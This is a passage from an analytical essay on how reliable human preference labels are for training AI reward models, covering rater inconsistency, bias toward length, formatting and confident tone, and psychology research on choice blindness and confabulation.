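This equals 68% when $p$ is 80%, and 59% when $p$ is about 71%. So a rater who changes her mind in a third of cases may still lean clearly towards one answer. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this kind of variation, and with enough labels it can recover the lean. A reward model can also predict a rater's labels more accurately than she repeats them. If she repeats 68% of her choices, a model that always predicted the answer she leans towards could be right up to 80% of the time.

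This simplified calculation treats every pair as equally difficult and counts a rater who moved to "about the same" as having switched sides. The results do not separate those cases from real reversals.

The test was also small, with only 75 comparisons, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%. The range should be even wider because only ten people made all the judgements. The difference between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance, though it is in the direction Wang and colleagues assumed when they gave strong preferences more weight in HelpSteer2-Preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* went further and tested its reward model only on strong preferences.

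These labels may be more or less stable than other preference labels. An AI model had selected the pairs in which the stored facts made the biggest difference, which should have made the choices easier to repeat. But liking an answer that brings up your own life may depend more on your mood than judging its accuracy would.

People can be much steadier on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, their scores never changed by more than one point. Yet different raters' scores for overall similarity had a correlation of only 0.47, so individuals can be consistent while disagreeing with each other. One point is also a large change on a five-point scale. On the preference scale that the ChatGPT users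 had, it could turn a slight preference into a tie.

### Identical replies with different scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the much stronger claim that many labels do not reflect a real preference. They rely on two existing datasets of ratings on a scale of about 100 points rather than choices between two answers.

For the first dataset, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people £9 an hour to talk to language models about topics of their choice. Participants scored each reply with a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and showed no number. For the second, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts.

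Ghafouri and colleagues used a program to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

The PluriHarms figure overstates rater error. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. In one of the four, raters scored a question about pupils' personal details 23 points higher, on average, than a question about how the school records grades. A rater who scored those two prompts 20 points apart would count as inconsistent despite doing what the task asked.

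For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues report an overall inconsistency rate of 20%, but they also report that the typical rater was inconsistent on 56% of pairs. An appendix gives a similar figure, 55%, for a pool of 43,933 pairs instead of 683. They do not explain why this pool is so much larger. If it includes different replies to the same prompt, many of the apparent inconsistencies are simply raters preferring some replies to others.

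In 44 cases, one person gave different scores to identical replies from the same model to the same prompt. The scores were 35 points apart on average. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching, an outdoor treasure hunt, at 89 and 15.

These cases show that large inconsistencies happen, but not how often. Ghafouri and colleagues included an identical repeat only if its scores were at least 15 points apart, and they do not report how many others had closer scores. That number could be 50 or several hundred.

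Some of the 44 cases may not be repeats over time. After the first message of a PRISM conversation, participants saw two replies from the same model together, and the model could easily have produced the same reply twice. In one of the 44 cases, the reply answers a thank-you message and mentions tips about investing money. The same person is unlikely to have received that reply, word for word, in two separate conversations.

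If so, the participant was scoring two copies of the same text within seconds. That would still be odd, but an unstable preference would be unlikely to explain it. Of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues describe in detail, four include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started near the middle, which is a guess, some participants may have scored one copy and left the other's slider untouched.

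The "Hello" ratings are more likely to come from separate conversations, since someone could open several with the same word. But participants saw replies to their opening message from up to four different models, so the same greeting from a model could have been the best reply on one screen and the worst on another. A slider score can therefore change because the other replies changed, which can't happen when a rater repeats the same pairwise comparison. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider is also more demanding than a simple choice and makes each person's scores noisier.

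Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four groups by reading the prompts and replies:

- They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning that the rater gave a score without having any opinion. The idea comes from Converse (1964), who found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers.
- They classed 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. One person gave a neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
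- They put four down to confusion or careless reading. In one, the model had only repeated the user's question, and the rater scored this failure at 47 and 1.
- They classed one as a real opinion that had not yet settled.

Ghafouri and colleagues inferred the raters' state of mind from the kind of content, so their classification of all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes is not independent evidence that people lack firm views on how good a greeting is, though that is plausible. They say that the groups are interpretations and that they could not observe what raters were thinking.

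### Could inattention explain the differences?

A simpler explanation is that people were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items. They also argue that random carelessness would not depend on wording and content, as these inconsistencies do. They do not report separate results for raters who passed the checks, so readers cannot verify the first claim. The second can be tested on three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent in meaning.

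| Topic of the two prompts | Average scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Someone who moved the slider at random would do so on all three topics. Only 5% of people gave very different scores to the harmless questions about executives, so random scoring probably accounts for no more than a few percentage points on the other two topics. This supports Ghafouri and colleagues.

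It does not rule out satisficing, though. A question about a banker's degree is obviously harmless, so even a rater who skims will score it correctly. The reactor prompts are harder. One mentions ignoring alarms, while the other begins with a request for maximum power output and mentions suppressing shutdown mechanisms only at the end. A rater who stopped reading halfway could easily find the second prompt less dangerous, but so could one who read every word and knew nothing about reactors.

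Ghafouri and colleagues treat inattention and sensitivity to wording as rival explanations. Either would also fit the 15-point drop in the average score, which random mistakes alone would be unlikely to produce. In the effort model the two are linked, because a rater who reads less is more affected by whatever stands out. To separate them, researchers would need to use prompts like these and find out what each rater read, as de Langis and colleagues did in their own study.

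### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues' most widely relevant claim is about consequences. They report that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This result does not use the repeated or similar items described above. It uses a separate measure, based on how much a person's scores vary within a theme such as self-harm or privacy:

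$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of a rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of that rater's scores picked at random}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the person's scores for one theme vary about as much as their scores for a random mixture of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

Removing people with high ratios could remove careful readers and keep those who react to the topic alone, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues wrote versions of each prompt that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, and selected prompts from across that range. Suppose five prompts about self-harm deserve scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. A careful rater who gives exactly those scores has a variance of 800. If her scores on other themes are similarly spread, her ratio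 is about 1, and she looks inconsistent. A rater who sees the word "self-harm" and gives all five prompts a 90 has a ratio of zero and looks perfectly consistent.

People with lower ratios also gave higher harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive, but some of the correlation could come from people who rate everything on an alarming topic as very harmful. In the same example, the person who gave every self-harm prompt a 90 has a higher average than the careful rater, whose average is 50.

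The size of the effect is also uncertain. Ghafouri and colleagues say that removing inconsistent raters raises the average harm score by 13 points, but in their analysis 13 points is the difference between the more and less consistent halves of the raters. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The figure of 18.6% is also hard to trace. In the appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters at a time and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is close to 18.6%, but they do not say that they calculated the figure this way. If they did, removing the inconsistent raters changed the verdict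 on 11% of prompts, not 18.6%.

Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many verdicts would change if they removed half of the raters at random, so it is unclear how much of even the 11% is due to inconsistency. PluriHarms contains many borderline prompts, on which random removal could also change the verdict. Only changes beyond that number would be due to inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters or giving them less weight would produce a better reward model.

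## Do raters favour length, confidence and style over substance?

Raters who skip parts of an answer can still see how long it is, how it is laid out and how confident it sounds. In at least some preference data, length, formatting and confident tone each correlate with being preferred. These preferences aren't necessarily mistakes, because a longer answer often contains more useful information and clear formatting makes an answer easier to use. The best evidence of a mistake is for confident tone, though most of it comes from one early experiment.

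### Taste or shortcut?

A rater has a taste for a feature if she would still favour it after reading and checking everything. She is using a shortcut if she relies on the feature instead of checking, for example by assuming that an answer is correct because it sounds confident. The labels record only her choice, so they don't show whether it came from a taste or a shortcut.

Some tests could tell the two apart:

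| Test | If it is a taste | If it is a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Ask raters to find factual errors in answers with and without the feature | They find a similar share of the errors in both | They miss more errors in answers with the feature |
| Give raters more time, or point out errors they missed | Most choices stay the same | Many choices change |
| Stop raters from seeing at a glance which answer is longer | The preference for the longer answer stays | The preference weakens |

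The best way to show that a feature such as formatting affects raters' choices is an experiment that changes only that feature and keeps the content fixed. This does not by itself show that raters are making a mistake, because someone who prefers a bulleted list to the same words in a paragraph isn't wrong.

### Longer answers win more often

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that sometimes asks users to choose between answers from two unnamed models. Users chose an answer 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (very roughly 1,500 words) longer than the other, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. With a difference that large, the shorter answer may often have left out something the user needed.

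Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, found that ratings of overall quality rose with length only until answers became repetitive.

Sites that rank models by users' votes have tried to remove the effect of length. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, set out a method for the voting site that later became the company Arena. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, published it in August 2024. The method adds style to the Bradley-Terry model. With length as the only style feature, it is

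$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z)}}, \qquad z = \frac{L_A-L_B}{L_A+L_B}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of each model, $L$ is the length of its answer in tokens, and $\gamma$ is the advantage of being longer. Dividing by the total length makes $z$ a relative difference, so answers of 520 and 500 tokens give a $z$ of about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. The full version has similar terms for headers, bold text and lists, so ranking by $\beta$ alone estimates how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

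In 2024, the adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B. In Scale AI's September 2025 ranking, controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

Length also matters much more than the other style features in these regressions. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later analysis of votes on the same site, gives coefficients of 0.238 for length, 0.029 for headers, 0.020 for lists, 0.014 for bold text and close to zero for emojis. If these are effects per standard deviation, the usual way to make such features comparable, a typical difference in length would give the longer response a 56% chance of winning an otherwise even match.

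Adjusting a ranking for length can also remove credit for substance, so the adjusted ranking is not a ranking by substance. Suppose a model writes more than its rival on some prompts because it covers them more thoroughly. If those answers win more often, the regression attributes the extra wins to length, and the model loses credit for being thorough. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem and give the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better.

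Scale AI's regression also included loading time, and slower answers won more often. Scale AI suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, but allows that some unmeasured factor may explain the correlation. For example, a model that spends longer on a prompt may produce a better answer. The apparent effect of length may likewise reflect differences in quality.

### Is it the length or the information?

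Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. They divide an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability includes correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They measure it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer one could not have predicted from the prompt.

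Hu and colleagues tested this on 805 prompts by asking GPT-4 to write answers in different styles and comparing each version with its normal answer. One version was three copies of the normal answer, which added length but no information, and it lost to the original more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. When they asked GPT-4 only for more detail or more brevity, the detailed answers beat the normal ones and the concise answers lost.

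In these tests, length alone was not enough to win. This supports the view that a preference for longer answers is often a reasonable preference for fuller ones. But the judge was also GPT-4, and people may judge differently. In one case Hu and colleagues describe, about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose a very long answer and people chose the short one.

The experiment also used padding that almost anyone would notice. A rater can reject an answer repeated three times in a row without reading it closely. Padding is harder to spot when an answer restates its main point in new words or adds plausible but false details. Entropy would not separate these details from useful ones, because an invented fact can be just as unpredictable as a true one. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines told raters to penalise padding, but these results do not show how well people spot it when it reads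 smoothly.

### The same words, read and heard

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, compared raters who read replies with raters who listened to the same replies. They chose 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two replies, and turned the replies into speech with a text-to-speech program. They randomly assigned participants in the United States to read or listen, and kept data from 94. Each participant scored up to 20 pairs with the same kind of slider that PRISM used. Listeners had to play each reply to the end the first time, while readers could skim.

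Longer replies got higher scores in both groups, but the slope of score against length was 28% lower for listeners (3.52) than for readers (4.92). Both groups received the same words, so the slopes should have been about the same if raters liked longer replies only for the information in them. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners rely on length less because they cannot skim or see how long a reply is, which would fit raters using length as a shortcut.

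Listeners may have had a good reason to like long replies less, because a long reply takes longer to hear than to read. The statistical evidence is also weak, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference in slopes (0.03 to 3.02) only just excludes zero. Broukhim and colleagues used replies of naturally different lengths, so the longer ones may also have been better. In smaller follow-up tests on 30 prompts, the effect of length varied with the voice, and it nearly disappeared when participants also heard the earlier conversation instead of reading it. The 28% figure is therefore unlikely to hold for every kind of audio.

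Listening also did much more than reduce length bias. Listeners' and readers' average scores favoured the same reply for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would give. The two groups favoured different replies for 68% of the 40 prompts that made sense only in light of the previous turn, compared with 35% of the other prompts.

Reply order gives a clearer sign of a shortcut in this experiment than length does. Both groups tended to give the second reply a higher score, and because Broukhim and colleagues balanced the order, differences in quality do not explain this. The result makes it more plausible that HelpSteer2-Preference raters, who chose Response 2 more often than Response 1, also favoured what they read last. However, those raters saw both responses before scoring either, while the readers in this experiment saw the replies one after the other.

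The experiment also adds a little to the thin evidence on fatigue. At the average pace, the 20-pair session took readers about 26 minutes and listeners about 45. Participants worked faster as they went on, yet their average scores did not change. Broukhim and colleagues take this as a sign of growing efficiency, not declining effort. But raters can become less accurate while their average score stays level, and the experiment had no correct answers to compare the scores with.

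### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues set out to test whether a confident tone makes raters miss false statements. Factual correctness is not a matter of taste, so such misses would be good evidence of a shortcut.

The study began with 900 outputs from four language models and from human writers, who summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. One group of crowd workers checked each output for ten types of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, repeating material or getting a fact wrong. A separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by their own standards. Refusals lowered the quality ratings most. Factual errors, and errors that misrepresented something in the request, lowered them much less.

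That could mean that raters cared little about facts or that they didn't notice when facts were wrong. To check raters' attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an output that the model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these outputs as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, although an answer to the wrong question is no more likely to contain false statements. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression of an answer, which then affects how they judge each error type.

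For the main experiment, they added hidden instructions to the prompts. One told the model to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if it did not know the topic. Another told it to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive. The other two asked for simple language, as if for a child, and complex language, as if from an expert. They ran five models with each of these instructions and with ordinary prompts, producing 1,500 outputs. A third group of raters confirmed that the instructions changed the tone and language as intended, though these raters also tended to see simple answers as less assertive.

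The instructions could also have changed how many errors the models made. So Hosking and colleagues checked a subset of 300 outputs carefully themselves and compared their own error rates with those of the crowd workers. These are the rates for factual errors, leaving out refusals:

| Instruction to the model | Errors found by crowd workers | Errors found by Hosking and colleagues | Crowd rate as a share of the careful rate |
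|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Low assertiveness | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| High assertiveness | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although a more careful count found about twice as many there as in the hesitant ones. Crowd workers also marked fewer assertive answers than hesitant ones as misrepresenting the request (2.6% against 8.5%), while the more careful count found more (19.3% against 14.6%). Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors crowd workers reported.

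The last column is only a rough guide, because crowd workers judged all of the outputs while Hosking and colleagues judged a small subset. The careful rates match counts of 6 errors in 48 hesitant answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. Even with so few answers, the gap between crowd and careful rates is reliably wider for assertive answers (22 points) than for hesitant ones (5 points). The difference between assertive and ordinary answers (16 points) could easily be due to chance. Hosking and colleagues also say that their own labels are not strictly unbiased, since they were testing their own hypothesis.

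The hesitant and assertive answers differed in content as well as tone. When Hosking and colleagues asked one model how to make sloe gin, the hesitant version said it didn't know much about sloe gin and described ordinary gin instead, while the assertive version gave a recipe. They noticed that hesitant answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims. A rater can check two claims more thoroughly than ten, so part of the difference in how raters judged the answers may come from the amount of checking rather than the tone. A cleaner experiment would keep the claims the same and change only words such as "probably" and "certainly".

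The raters also worked quickly. Hosking and colleagues paid 60 pence per pair of answers, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, a rater had to read the prompt and both answers and look for seven types of error. Raters had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but few could have looked up much. Tone may influence people less when they have time to check, as the effort model predicts, but this experiment did not vary the time.

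The raters who looked for errors also scored overall quality, and their scores followed the errors more closely than those of the group that rated only quality. This suggests that people penalise errors more when prompted to look for them. However, this result compares the first group's scores with that group's own error marks, and someone who has just marked an answer as wrong may lower its score simply to be consistent.

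### Does RLHF make models sound more confident?

If raters reward confidence, training on their labels could produce more confident models. In the 2023 data, more assertive answers got higher quality ratings (correlation 0.68). Hosking and colleagues point out that causation could run either way, since raters may perceive a good answer as more assertive.

Hosking and colleagues then compared Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model trained with RLHF, with Command 52B, a Cohere model trained on preference scores without the same kind of reinforcement learning. Llama 2's answers were more assertive than Command's at the same rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF may raise assertiveness more than it raises quality.

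The comparison is weak evidence for that claim, because the two models came from different companies and differed in size and training data. Testing the claim properly would require training the same base model with and without RLHF, as Hosking and colleagues suggest. The comparison is more useful for showing that a less assertive model can receive the same quality ratings as a more assertive one, as Command 52B did.

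### Confidence in later preference data

More recent data suggest that people do not reward confidence everywhere. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven preference datasets without deciding beforehand which features to look for. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learned to describe these differences with 32 features, about four of which were active for a given pair. GPT-5 described each feature in words, based on examples. A regression then estimated how much more often an answer won when it had the feature, with the difference in word count held constant.

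| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, an early dataset of human preference labels | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| Reddit, where upvotes serve as preferences | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give a personal opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
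| Community Alignment, where one model writes answers meant to reflect diverse values | Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 (not significant) |

The PRISM result is easy to explain, because its participants often discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, where many people want a model to lay out several views. They also disliked a model that would not engage at all. People can reasonably want a model to be less confident about opinions than about facts.

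The HH-RLHF result is consistent with Hosking and colleagues, but the feature combines expressing uncertainty with failing to answer, so raters may have disliked those answers because they were unhelpful. Movva and colleagues are more worried that a model trained on such labels might learn to avoid admitting any uncertainty. They cite Zhou and colleagues (2024), who found more overconfidence after training on HH-RLHF.

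These figures are correlations, and Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure the features caused people's choices. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so their analysis shows where people choose confident answers but does not test whether confidence makes people miss errors. The 2023 experiment remains more direct evidence on that question.

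### Formatting

Movva and colleagues found that in votes from the Arena site, answers with Markdown-style formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type, had a win rate 19 points higher after controlling for length. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers in paragraphs instead of bullet points had a win rate 48 points lower.

The 19 points are hard to reconcile with the small formatting coefficients from the same site. If those coefficients are effects per standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation ahead in all three of headers, lists and bold text would win only about 52% of otherwise even matches.

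One likely reason for the difference is that the site's own regression controls for which models wrote the answers, while the regression by Movva and colleagues does not. If the best models also use the most formatting, some of the 19 points are due to differences between the models. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the two analyses also used different samples of votes and measured formatting differently. Still, the 19-point figure is too uncertain to treat as the effect of adding headings to an answer.

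Scale AI's data suggest that formatting matters to some extent. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned plain text through the interface Scale AI used, and both ranked low. When Scale AI controlled for Markdown alone, o3 rose from ninth place to fifth. However, this result is observational, and o3 was back in ninth place when Scale AI applied all the style controls together.

Formatting would be easier to test experimentally than length or tone. A program can strip the headings and bullet points from an answer without changing a word, and researchers could then show the two versions to different raters. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomised trials on length and Markdown, but none of the formatting results here comes from such a trial.

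Even if a trial found that formatting had a large effect on raters' choices, the effect could reflect taste. Headings help people find what they need, and the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines list formatting as a legitimate criterion below correctness. Community Alignment records who gave each label, so Movva and colleagues could estimate each person's preferences separately. The preference for lists or paragraphs varied far more from person to person than any other preference they measured. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Such a large minority would be surprising if everyone were using formatting as the same shortcut for judging quality.

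A rater who likes lists may also check a neat list less carefully than a dense paragraph, in which case taste would not fully explain the rater's choice. Researchers could test this by putting the same false statement in both formats and counting how many raters notice it, much as Hosking and colleagues did with tone.

### When raters disagree about style

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, offer the most detailed evidence that many differences between raters come from taste. They used the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs, each judged by four people. In 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, raters preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. Zhang and colleagues read samples of these pairs and recorded possible reasons for the disagreement, allowing more than one per pair.

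| Possible cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, the user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Two careful raters could read both in full and choose differently. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. They accept that raters favour longer answers on average, but find that individuals often differ in how much detail they want.

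This is a good reason not to treat every choice of a longer answer as a failure of attention. But Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the pairs without asking the raters. When one answer is seven times as long as the other, length is an easy explanation, whatever the raters' actual reasons. Three of the researchers also classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, with only moderate agreement (a kappa of about 0.6).

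A more basic limit is that the study covered only pairs on which raters disagreed. If a shared bias leads all the raters to the same wrong answer, that pair is left out. The 14% and 24% figures for errors are therefore weak evidence of how often raters choose a wrong answer together. To estimate that, researchers would need to fact-check pairs on which everyone agreed.

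## Can people tell what moved their choices?

Zhang and colleagues had to infer from the answers why raters disagreed. Asking the raters would work only if people know what moved their choices, and psychologists have argued about this for almost fifty years. Their experiments show that people sometimes confabulate, meaning that they sincerely give a reason that did not produce the choice, but not how often this happens in ordinary decisions. Only one of the experiments below used a preference-labelling task, and it had 50 participants.

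### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. On their view, someone explaining a choice works out what would plausibly lead a person to choose that way, much as an onlooker would, rather than remembering how she made it.

In their best-known experiment, presented as a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. All four pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it had mattered, almost everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson admit that some people may have denied it to avoid looking silly.

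Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that position may not have been the real cause of people's choices. People may have compared the stockings from left to right and moved on to the next pair whenever it was as good as the one before. In that case they were judging quality, and position only decided which pair they looked at last.

A calculation shows that this could produce the result. Suppose a shopper compares her current favourite with the next pair, sees no difference, and keeps one of the two at random. After three such comparisons, she ends up with the fourth pair 50% of the time, the third 25% of the time, and the first and second 12.5% of the time each. She is four times as likely to end up with the last pair as the first, although she never favours a later pair over an earlier one.

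This explains people's choices better than the reasons they gave. A shopper who saw no difference could have said so, but people claimed the pair they chose was better. Antony, a philosopher who wrote a commentary on Newell and Shanks's article, replies that the experiment was practically an invitation to confabulate, because there was no good reason to prefer any of the four pairs and so any reason a person gave had to be wrong. She compares it to testing colour vision in dim light, which reveals little about how well people see colours in daylight.

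In preference labelling, a rater has a real reason to report when one answer contains a glaring error. But raters for HelpSteer2-Preference could not mark a tie and had to explain their choice in writing, so a rater with two almost equally good answers was in much the same position as the people in the stockings study.

### Plausible reasons and real ones

Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments is closer to judging a written answer. Students watched an interview with a teacher who spoke with a European accent. Half saw him act warmly, and half saw him act coldly. His appearance and accent were the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm version rated them as attractive, while most who saw the cold version rated them as irritating. The students denied that their opinion of the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version said instead that his appearance,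 accent and mannerisms had made them like him less.

A preference rater could get cause and effect backwards in the same way. She might like an answer because it sounds confident, judge it accurate because she likes it, and sincerely write that she chose it for its accuracy. Hosking and colleagues suspected a similar effect when crowd workers marked extra factual errors in answers whose only fault was being irrelevant.

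People can also say that something influenced them when it didn't. Other students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one rating. So a rater who says the formatting swayed her may be wrong too.

We can't estimate from these experiments how often people are wrong in general. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose the situations largely because they expected people to make mistakes about them, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no better.

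They also describe an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that tested when people's reports of what influenced them are accurate. Participants read a long job application from a woman who wanted to work as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The participants judged her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each judgement. A separate group, who never saw the application, predicted what effect such details would have.

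| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with the actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that the readers and the observers relied on the same common-sense theories. Most people know that good grades suggest intelligence, so both groups were right about that judgement. Common sense was unreliable for the other three judgements, and the readers did no better than the observers.

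The low correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each is based on only five details, so the true value of the correlation estimated at 0.11 could be anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.90. Each reader also saw only one version of the application, so the results are averages over groups and cannot show whether any individual reader knew what had influenced her judgement.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, that participants may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect, and that the comparison with observers is confounded. One problem with that comparison is that a reader may know exactly why she judged the applicant intelligent, while an observer guesses the reason correctly from common sense. Their reports will then match even though only the reader had inside knowledge.

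For preference labelling, the accuracy of a rater's report matters more than its source. Comparing raters with observers is still useful, because if an outsider who had seen only the two answers could write the same reasons as the rater, the rater's reasons add little to the label.

### Swapped faces

The stockings experiment shows a pattern across a group but cannot prove that any one person's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to do that in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it.

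After excluding two people who had seen how the trick worked, Johansson and colleagues had 354 swaps to analyse. People noticed only 46 of them (13%) at the time. Even those who had unlimited time and less similar faces noticed no more than 27%. The total across all conditions was at most 26%, including swaps that people identified only in an interview afterwards, some of them doubtful. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness".

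Some of the explanations had to be false, because they mentioned a feature that only the swapped face had. Others fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Many were too general to connect with either face.

Johansson and colleagues found no difference in length, emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of swapped and unswapped choices, so a detailed and confident reason is not necessarily true. They also mention a radical interpretation, that people confabulate most of the time and that truthful reports, rather than confabulation, need proof. The similarity does not establish this, because a true explanation and a sincere mistake can sound alike.

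People also overestimated their ability to notice swaps. Of those who had noticed none, 84% said they would have noticed one. A rater's confidence that she would catch such a mistake is therefore poor evidence that she would.

The effect extends beyond photographs. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall and colleagues had people choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents and asked them to try their choice again. People detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

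Such results depend partly on what clues people have. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people sometimes confidently rejected the outcome they wanted when they had reached it through the wrong action. This suggests that people check what they did as well as what they got, so removing clues about the action could make a swap harder to notice.

### Swapped answers in a labelling task

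*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used the same method with preference labels. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific. Each read 20 prompts from HH-RLHF, saw two short answers to each prompt side by side, and chose the better one. On ten of these trials, they then saw a new page with one answer, labelled as their choice in the heading, and explained why it was better. On four of those ten, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

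Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people pointed out none. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94% for the share that went undetected. The interval treats the swaps as independent, but 11 people made all 18 detections, so the real uncertainty is greater.

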